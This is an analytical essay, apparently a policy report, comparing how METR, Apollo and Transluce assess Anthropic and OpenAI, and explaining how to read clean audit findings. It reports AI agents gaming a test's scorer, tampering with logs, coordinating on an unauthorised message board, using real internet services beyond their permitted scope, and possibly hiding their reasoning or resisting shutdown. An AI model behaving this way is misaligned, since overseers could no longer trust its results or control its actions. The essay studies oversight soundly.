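Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. That should let METR hear about problems in ordinary conversation, without a formal interview. Employees don't need permission to talk, though some may still hesitate to criticise their managers to outsiders.

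OpenAI's assessors also have no access to Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, calls this a glaring omission. A search of the relevant channels could lead an assessor to disagreements that were never recorded in formal documents. Slack also holds personal conversations and unrelated business, which gives a developer some reason to keep outsiders out, but OpenAI could at least allow supervised searches for agreed terms.

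### How long the work lasts

Lack of time limited METR's investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material to review in that time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

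Three people on site for six days would have 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people will have about 500 over four months. Even allowing for the work the Hugging Face team did elsewhere, Apollo should be able to read far more of the evidence itself.

Transluce has six weeks for the pilot, including Christmas and New Year. It can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A request that took a week to resolve would use up a sixth of the pilot. Transluce has promised a public account of these requests, which should also include how long OpenAI took to answer them, since a late approval can limit the audit almost as much as a refusal.

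The follow-up planned for early 2027 should last about eight weeks. Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release them. The second change would be a substantial improvement, because a good test is of little use if managers ignore its results.

### Who may redact and who may publish

Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. Agreeing on the categories early helps because neither side knows yet which findings will be embarrassing. Once a company has seen a damaging draft, it can convince itself that the damaging findings are trade secrets.

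OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything that an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could use this wording to request the removal of much of what Transluce learns. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo might then have to publish a conclusion that readers can't check, although it may explain how the redactions affect their ability to check it.

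Apollo calls its right to describe these constraints "meta-transparency". The right gives OpenAI a reason to keep its requests modest, because a report full of complaints about redactions would make the company look bad. But a reader who learns that OpenAI removed two pages on monitoring still doesn't know whether they contained a trivial technical detail or the most alarming result in the study.

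The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of Transluce's terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argued in September that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. If Transluce found that OpenAI's deception tests work well on three released models but badly on an unreleased one, its public report could cover only the three released models. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its next product's capabilities private, but it could protect that interest by delaying publication until the model's release instead of banning publication.

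A warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it. METR asked for timely publication, and OpenAI includes disclosure periods in its protocols. Such periods are normal in computer security, where they give a company time to fix a weakness before criminals learn about it. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would stop a company from withholding a report indefinitely on the grounds that it needs time to fix a weakness.

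Publication rights can vary within one company. In Anthropic's three-tier scheme, only evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish subject to redactions, which they may dispute publicly. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights but much better access.

### How disputes end

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first talks to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

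This is better than leaving the final decision to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and its members have to weigh the public's interest in the findings against the company's interest in its secrets. METR's main recourse in a dispute with Anthropic is to complain publicly about a redaction. It can't show readers the redacted evidence, so they would have to decide which organisation to trust.

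An outside arbitrator would help in both cases. Before the work begins, the two sides could choose someone with the technical knowledge to understand the material and a duty to keep it confidential. The arbitrator would read the disputed passage and decide within about two weeks whether it fell into an agreed category. The developer would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets, but the added risk is small because it has already let six into its offices.

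### One finding under both sets of terms

Suppose an engineer wants to tell an assessor that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks during a training run because it was slowing the work down. The company claims in its safety case that the system ran throughout.

Someone at Anthropic who knew that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks could tell a METR employee over lunch, since the information involves no customer data, privileged legal advice or model architecture. METR could then use its internal access to look for a gap in the monitoring records, and report the outage and that the safety case was wrong. Anthropic couldn't block the report. It might be able to make METR remove technical details of the monitor, but METR could say publicly that it disagreed.

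The finding could still go unpublished at Anthropic. If the company's lawyers had already investigated the lapse, attorney-client privilege could keep METR from reading their report. Anthropic also regards some details of how it trains its models as commercially sensitive, so whether the finding was redacted would depend largely on how precisely the company had defined the redaction categories.

At OpenAI, the engineer would first need to be on Apollo's approved list. If she weren't, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before hearing her account, and she might well decide to keep quiet, especially after the dismissals. If OpenAI approved the conversation, the lapse would also have to involve the models and periods that Apollo was assessing.

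Apollo still couldn't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. Access to monitoring records would give Apollo a fair chance of establishing it, because two weeks without entries would be conspicuous. OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact those records because they were confidential, but not because they were embarrassing. If OpenAI declined to attest and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions about monitoring. Readers would know that Apollo had been unable to confirm something, but not that the monitor had been off.

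The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a report based on gossip would be unfair to OpenAI and could mislead readers. The rule causes the most trouble when a problem leaves no written record. If a manager told the engineer in person to stop raising concerns, Apollo would have no log to check, and OpenAI would have to confirm in writing that one of its managers had silenced an employee.

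OpenAI's lawyers might advise against such a statement even if its safety staff wanted to be candid. ITPro reported that, in the week of the announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A written admission could become evidence in such a case. A fairer rule would let Apollo publish an account if two employees gave it independently, with OpenAI's denial printed beside it.

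### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

The assessors do not have the same access as employees. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes, Apollo said the terms of its pilot fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, though it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. An ordinary employee can message colleagues without asking whether they are on a list, but Von Arx says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all.

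Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The three dismissed researchers also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

OpenAI disputes that the access is superficial. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and to help establish best practices. OpenAI also argues that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots and to try different terms with different assessors, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there were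 no standards either.

Critics usually compare OpenAI's pilots with Anthropic's agreement with METR, which has the best terms Anthropic offers. At a lower tier of Anthropic's scheme, SecureBio can publish nothing without Anthropic's approval, whereas Apollo and Transluce can publish their conclusions without OpenAI's approval. METR gets much less favorable terms from OpenAI than from Anthropic, which suggests that the developer's willingness explains more of the difference than the evaluator's reputation does.

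The assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 will be a good test of OpenAI's intentions. The pilots will look like a cautious start if Transluce gets the broader access that the two organizations have discussed, but OpenAI's critics will have been right if it offers the same terms again.

### Can six people audit Anthropic?

METR has broad access but only six people to examine a whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell thinks this comparison weakens Anthropic's case, since large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that examiners have tested for decades.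 METR's six people will have to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests.

Krell is right that METR will leave a lot unread, but employees can tell its staff what to read. Suppose that one of 1,000 internal incident reports reveals a serious cover-up, and that METR has time to read 200. It has a 20% chance of finding that report if it picks at random, but needs to read only one if an engineer tells it which. A small team therefore depends heavily on employees' willingness to talk, and Anthropic's terms help more with this than a larger team with an approved list of contacts would.

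Tips from employees help METR find problems but do much less to show that there are none, because employees can report only what they have noticed. METR could partly make up for this by also checking a random sample of records and publishing how many it checked. Readers would then know how much of the company a favourable report was based on.

Other security specialists were more positive. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard. Krell also prefers the arrangement to having none, but wants Anthropic to enlarge the embedded team as its models become more capable. That would require METR to find more people and its donors to pay for them.

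## What published outside reviews of AI developers have concluded

The embedded assessments are too new to show what outsiders find when they work inside a developer. As of 23 November 2026, METR's *Updates*, a partial list of its publications, included no report from its team at Anthropic. The published reviews therefore come from earlier work under different arrangements, most of it done by METR, mainly at Anthropic.

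No developer paid for the work in the table, since METR takes no fees and the British government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Review | Who arranged it | Time and access | Developer's power over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage risk, October 2025 | Anthropic | Ten weeks; unredacted report, internal evidence, one private staff interview | Could remove confidential information; removed nothing | Risk is low, with reservations |
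| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic | Nine weeks; internal documents and survey questions | Could redact or veto; did neither | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence is inadequate |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI let the team in | Six days on site | Could redact | Agents cheated, coordinated and tried to tamper with logs |
| METR on the pace of research, November 2026 | Anthropic | 11 weeks; internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed much of the key evidence | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
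| AISI on hacking ability, July 2026 | AISI | Models with their hacking filters off; stopped after three days | Not reported | Agents left the permitted network in 19 cases |

### Low risk, with reservations

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Its safety policy didn't yet require such a report, and Anthropic described the work as an exercise, partly to try out internal and external review before important decisions depended on it.

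METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts Anthropic's main conclusion that Opus 4 added little risk through any of the nine routes to sabotage Anthropic had considered, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of a future model. METR published nine minor objections and three significant ones, which cast real doubt on particular claims. It published no critical objections, defined as those that would probably have changed the main conclusion.

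METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people reading that reasoning would notice a plan. METR replied that training could have taught the model to act on bad aims without ever writing about them, which it called "instinctual" reasoning. The model could have learnt to recognise tests in the same way, in which case Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than the company thought. METR still considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

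METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought a model of that time might conceivably have managed it if there were none.

METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, several of them about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward whenever it admits to a bad intention may learn to stop admitting it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but it might have gone uncorrected if METR hadn't asked for details.

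METR had less success checking other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies, but had managed only one such interview by the time it published. That employee's account didn't conflict with the replies. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and six significant objections. METR dropped some because Anthropic improved its report or answered the point, and it added a few new ones. The published review is therefore milder than METR's first reaction. A useful review should have this effect, but it means that readers cannot rank developers by counting the objections in the final versions.

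In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February version and one of the revised March version, so readers can compare the two. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR's October 2026 review covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

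### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's own tests could no longer measure how capable its models were, because the models scored too close to the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

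METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes an employee survey. The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%, although a 45% chance would be alarming.

Five of the 16 employees had originally given some other answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

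METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five employees hard when it followed up on their answers, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because careless answers then get corrected only if they are worrying. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that their answers would help decide whether a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules applied.

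METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone.

METR answered "uncertain" on one step of the argument, Anthropic's assumption that a model unable to fully automate research could not pose much of this risk. METR's reason was that a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still speed up AI research enormously.

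Anthropic had the right to veto this review but did not use it. A veto would have been awkward, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and people would have asked what had happened to it. The episode shows that a reviewer can publish serious criticism even when the developer could block it, but not how often developers block reviews, since those reviews would be missing from the record.

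METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "<1% chance". It also published a second version of the review, which omits the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio covered that subject in a separate pilot on an Anthropic risk report. It describes how an outside assessor could reach public conclusions about the risk after seeing the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and getting answers to follow-up questions.

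### Investigating failures

After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators' job was to find out what the AI agents had done and why. They already knew something had gone badly wrong, so they didn't have to judge whether OpenAI was right to call a risk low.

Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported on how OpenAI's agents behaved during a test of hacking skill. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be working separately.

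METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the first account of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident from anyone other than the companies involved, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and it contained figures that the companies hadn't published. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators spent most of their time on those days.

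The investigators spent six days on site and relied on AI agents to read the material. These limits probably make their findings about the aims of the agents they studied less reliable than their findings about what those agents did. Anyone with the logs can check whether an agent tried to alter a file, but it is much harder to work out what a thousand agents were trying to achieve. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators later admitted to lacking good approaches for understanding the aims of AI systems that work together.

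The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR asked companies to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It said those researchers should be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

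Developers have partly followed this advice. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems, as reported in The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article hostile to both organisations. METR has also tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies. Not all of this can be credited to the August report, because METR had already tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, and the attack itself had put the companies under heavy public pressure.

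### A government test that went wrong

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. AISI turned off the filters that normally block such work and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI found 19 cases in which agents acted outside the simulation. Two involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models.

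In both of OpenAI's cases, the model used real accounts or services on the internet while trying to complete its task. AISI judged these actions unauthorised and unnecessary for the task. It also acknowledged that it had never explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which may have contributed. Because the filters were off, the results are weak evidence of how often the public version of the model would do such things, but they show what the model may try when a boundary is unclear.

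AISI began the evaluation on 25 July and noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It contained the activity within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day and promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules.

Independence may not explain AISI's candour. As a government body, AISI doesn't need a developer's business, but Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, was also open about a similar incident. According to OpenAI's account, Irregular had mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website. Irregular told OpenAI, paused the tests and had the affected parties notified. Both testers had strong reasons to come forward, since outsiders had been affected and might have traced the activity themselves. An auditor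 who finds a fault that only the developer knows about is under much less pressure to report it.

### A conclusion that readers cannot check

In its most ambitious review of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff access to information that included scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, forecasts and interviews. METR published the results on 5 November.

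METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to the text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Benchmark scores alone had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that much of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility in May.

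Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had already doubted in May whether people could judge such gains accurately. If everyone were 12 times as productive and nothing else held the work back, Anthropic's models should have been improving far more than twice as fast.

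Inside access seems to have changed the views of METR's researchers, who revised their assessment of possible bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one sudden jump instead of a steady acceleration. The unreleased models' scores make that reading much harder to defend, and an auditor without inside access would not have had them.

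Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published review, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the redactions, but it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a reply, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a good one if acceleration is dangerous, but it also strongly favors the interests of a company that wants to keep its lead.

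McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but the two organisations may disagree about what follows from them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's position in September was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This was her reading of the report and the policy, not a formal finding. The two organisations' figures are also only loosely comparable, because METR's figure of two covers every cause of faster progress and Anthropic's covers only AI. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

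It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, even if that finding alarms people who worry about safety.

METR's pilot across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year also benefited from access. METR (2026) credits the breadth and depth of that work for a conclusion without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It warned that, in the coming months, AI agents running without permission would become substantially more likely to withstand attempts to shut them down. None of the four companies could veto the report, but METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

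### Sorting the conclusions

None of these reviews is a plain endorsement. METR came closest in 2025, when it approved Anthropic's redactions and agreed about all nine routes to sabotage, but it still had reservations about the reasoning. The May and October 2026 reviews also accept that the risk was low but criticise how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Reviewers have disagreed outright with Anthropic only on particular points, such as what the staff survey showed and perhaps now whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The Hugging Face investigation and AISI's test can't be compared in this way, because neither set out to check a developer's claim that a risk was low.

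The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, by contrast publishes the AI Safety Index without developers choosing the reviewers. It asks outside experts to grade the companies, using public information and whatever the companies choose to tell them. Neither of the 2025 editions gave any company more than a C+. These grades can be consistent with METR's seemingly milder verdicts, because a company can be poorly prepared overall while its current model poses little risk. The graders also couldn't have discovered that one of the 16 Anthropic employees hadn't answered the question, because METR learnt that from private correspondence.

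### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of independence

These reviews can't show whether more independent reviewers reach harsher conclusions, because the reviews differ in too many other ways. AISI studied hacking with the safeguards off, METR read Anthropic's arguments about sabotage, and the Index graded whole companies from outside. Any differences in their conclusions could come from the reviewer's position, its access or the question it asked.

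METR's two most detailed reviews of Anthropic date from October 2025 and May 2026, and the second was much harsher. Anthropic's power over publication was, if anything, greater for the second review. It had a general right of veto in 2026, while in 2025 both sides understood informally that it would check only for confidential information. The simplest explanation for the harsher review is that Anthropic's evidence was worse.

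The reviewed models may also have been safe enough that nearly any competent auditor would have agreed with the developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict auditor would accept 95% of developers' safety claims about such models and a lenient one would accept all of them. The strict auditor would still accept three claims out of three about 86% of the time, so METR's three agreements are almost no evidence of which kind of auditor it is. Its criticisms are better evidence, because an auditor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish an account of how the company miscounted its own survey.

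Developers also decided who could review them and when. A company that expects a damaging review can delay it or invite a different reviewer, and the public will see only the reviews that went ahead. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR back after the May review, but one company's behaviour is weak evidence of what the others would do.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of internal and outside review was in 2025, when Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the same sabotage report at the same time. But METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so the two judgements were not independent.

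A fair test would give the same unredacted report to two auditors, one chosen by the developer and one by someone else, and keep each from seeing the other's draft until both had finished. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, might arrange something like this, since it can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not yet asked for one as of September.

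## How to read a finding that no action is required

Suppose an auditor spends three months at a developer and concludes that the company tested its new models as its safety framework requires. The developer has nothing to fix and quotes the conclusion in its next press release. The company may well have earned that conclusion, but an auditor could write the same sentence, usually without lying, about a company that had skipped two of its tests.

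### What can produce a clean finding

Seven things could explain the auditor's conclusion, and more than one can apply to the same report.

| Cause | What happened in the example | What to look for in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound practice | The developer ran every test properly | Tests that the auditor reran and records it traced, with numbers |
| Weak criteria | The framework promises only "appropriate" testing | Vague standards, or standards that the company wrote or recently changed |
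| Narrow scope | The developer skipped tests only on internal models, which the audit left out | Excluded products, subsidiaries, dates or questions |
| Missing evidence | The auditor read the testing policy but never saw the logs | Reliance on interviews and policies; refused requests |
| High bar for severity | The auditor considered two skipped tests minor | The phrase "in all material respects", and whether the auditor defines it |
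| Faults fixed before the report | The developer ran the missing tests after reading a draft | An account of what changed between the draft and the final version |
| Softened reporting | The auditor knew about the skipped tests and called the testing "largely consistent" with the framework | Details in the body that don't fit the mild summary |

Softened reporting is the hardest of these to detect, because an auditor who hides a fault will probably leave out the evidence for it too. The best sign of sound practice is a description of work that would have exposed a fault, such as "We reran 12 of the 40 tests and got matching scores." A statement like "We discussed the testing process with management" doesn't meet this standard, because managers who had skipped a test could have described the process just as well.

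Comparing several audits can reveal weak criteria. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looks at how auditors checked eight large platforms against a European rule on disclosing influencer marketing. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the rule differently and checked it with varying rigour, so a pass didn't mean the same thing at each company.

An auditor can state, for each requirement, how serious a lapse must be to count as a failure. The accounting firm BDO did this when it audited the social network X. According to its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the firm allowed no margin on the duty to give authorities a single point of contact. An AI auditor could likewise state that one skipped cyberattack test counts as a failure but one late quarterly summary doesn't.

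If a company fixes faults before an audit is published, that is a good sign about its current state but a weaker one about its habits. A company that fixed six broken promises by summer, after an auditor found them in spring, may well break others by autumn. Readers can take this into account only if the auditor discloses what it dropped from its draft, as METR did in its 2025 review of Anthropic.

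### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. An auditor giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to state positively that the company complied in all material respects. An auditor giving limited assurance does less work and states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest otherwise. BDO worked to reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of subjects other than financial accounts.

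Even reasonable assurance leaves room for error, and the standard doesn't quantify it, so a reader can't tell whether the miss rate is 5% or 20%.

A limited assurance conclusion is close to "we found no fault", which is a much weaker claim than "there is no fault". Suppose a developer has 600 test records, and an auditor picks 30 at random and finds nothing wrong. If 60 of the 600 were faulty, the auditor would still have about a 4% chance of picking 30 good ones. The clean sample is therefore decent evidence that fewer than a tenth of the records are faulty, but very poor evidence that none are. If only one record is faulty, the auditor had a 5% chance of picking it, even if it conceals a disaster.

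A finding that no action is required can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically once an assumption no longer holds. For example, a report that found no problems with a model's safeguards might expire when the developer gives the model internet access.

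Auditors also limit who may rely on their reports. BDO wrote its report for X, the European Commission and the national regulator, but accepts responsibility for it only to X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Anyone else who reads the report and is harmed by an error in it will have trouble holding BDO to account.

### The chance that a fault remains

A clean finding makes a serious fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have a serious fault, and auditors miss 20% of faults and never report one that isn't there. The auditors catch 32 of the faulty developers and miss eight. The 60 sound developers also get clean reports, so eight of the 68 clean reports are wrong. The chance of a fault after a clean finding is therefore about 12%, down from 40% before the audit.

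For the general case, let *p* now stand for the chance of a fault before the audit and *m* for the auditor's miss rate. Then

chance of a fault after a clean finding = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If the auditors missed 80% of faults instead, 32 of 92 clean reports, or about 35%, would be wrong. The audit would have cost just as much but lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 40% to 35%.

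| Chance of a fault before the audit | After a clean finding, if the auditor misses 20% | If it misses 50% | If it misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | 32% | 54% | 65% |

The assumption about false alarms makes little difference here. If auditors wrongly accused 10% of the sound developers, the 12% in the example would rise to 13%.

Narrow scope matters far more. An auditor misses every fault outside its scope, so *m* is 100% for those faults and a clean finding does not change their risk. Suppose a fault is equally likely to lie inside or outside the scope, and the auditor misses 20% of the faults inside. Its overall miss rate is then 60%, and the chance of a fault after a clean finding is 29%, more than twice what it would be if the auditor missed only 20% of all faults.

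Softening or redacting findings also raises the miss rate for anyone who reads only the published version. If the auditor finds 80% of faults but a quarter of those never reach the public, the public's miss rate is 40% and the remaining risk is 21%.

A second clean report can help a great deal. If the second auditor also misses 20% of faults, independently of the first, the chance of a fault falls from 12% to about 3%. But the chance stays at 12% if both auditors miss the same faults, perhaps because they read the same incomplete records or left out the same models. If the second auditor would miss 60% of the faults that got past the first, the chance is about 7%. A reader should therefore check whether the second auditor gathered its own evidence before taking comfort from its report.

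The pollution audits in Gujarat are a rare case in which someone measured both numbers. For particulates under the old system, *p* was 59% and *m* was about 88%, so the formula gives a 56% chance of a violation after a clean report, three percentage points lower than without the report.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of the old system's reports were falsely clean. Since clean reports are a subset of all reports, at least 29% of them were false. Under the reformed system, that minimum fell to about 6%. If we assume the reforms also cut the miss rate for particulates by 80%, a clean particulate reading would have left about a 20% chance of a violation, down from 56%. That is still high enough that a neighbour with asthma might want a second reading.

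Nobody has measured either number for AI developers. A regulator could estimate the miss rate by rechecking a random sample of audits, or a developer could plant gaps in a set of records and count how many the auditor finds. An auditor that found 16 of 20 planted gaps would have a miss rate of 20% in that test. It would probably do worse on real faults, which people may have tried to hide.

Even without such figures, readers can use the formula to check their own reasoning. Anyone who feels sure a developer is safe after one clean report must believe that faults were rare to begin with or that the auditor misses very few, and should be able to say why.

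### PwC and Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy. The resulting order took effect in 2012 and required an outside assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC delivered clean assessments in 2013, 2015 and 2017. In the first, which the FTC kept confidential for five years, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (PwC, 2018).

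In March 2018, news reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. The data came from 87 million people. EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, pointed out that the harvesting happened before PwC prepared its 2017 report. The FTC reopened its investigation and announced a $5 billion settlement in July 2019. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) explains the FTC's allegation that Facebook had failed to keep its commitments under the order. Because Facebook settled, no court ruled on the allegation.

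In one of the alleged deceptions, users could limit their information to friends, but outside developers could still get it through apps those friends used. Some favoured developers kept this access well into 2018, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019). Chopra voted against the settlement because he thought it was too weak, and noted that these failures took place while PwC was assessing the company.

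A reader who treated three clean reports as independent evidence could have badly underestimated the chance of a fault. Suppose a practice that ran through all three periods had a 40% prior chance of a fault. If PwC had missed 20% of faults and made independent mistakes each time, three clean reports would have cut that chance to about 0.5%. But PwC was assessing the same client each time, under criteria that the client controlled, so its mistakes were unlikely to be independent.

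The reports contained several warnings. In 2017 PwC judged Facebook's programme against "Company-specific criteria" and left out any business that Facebook had bought but ran separately. In its opinion, PwC used "reasonable assurance" to describe how well the controls protected users, rather than how sure it was of its own conclusion.

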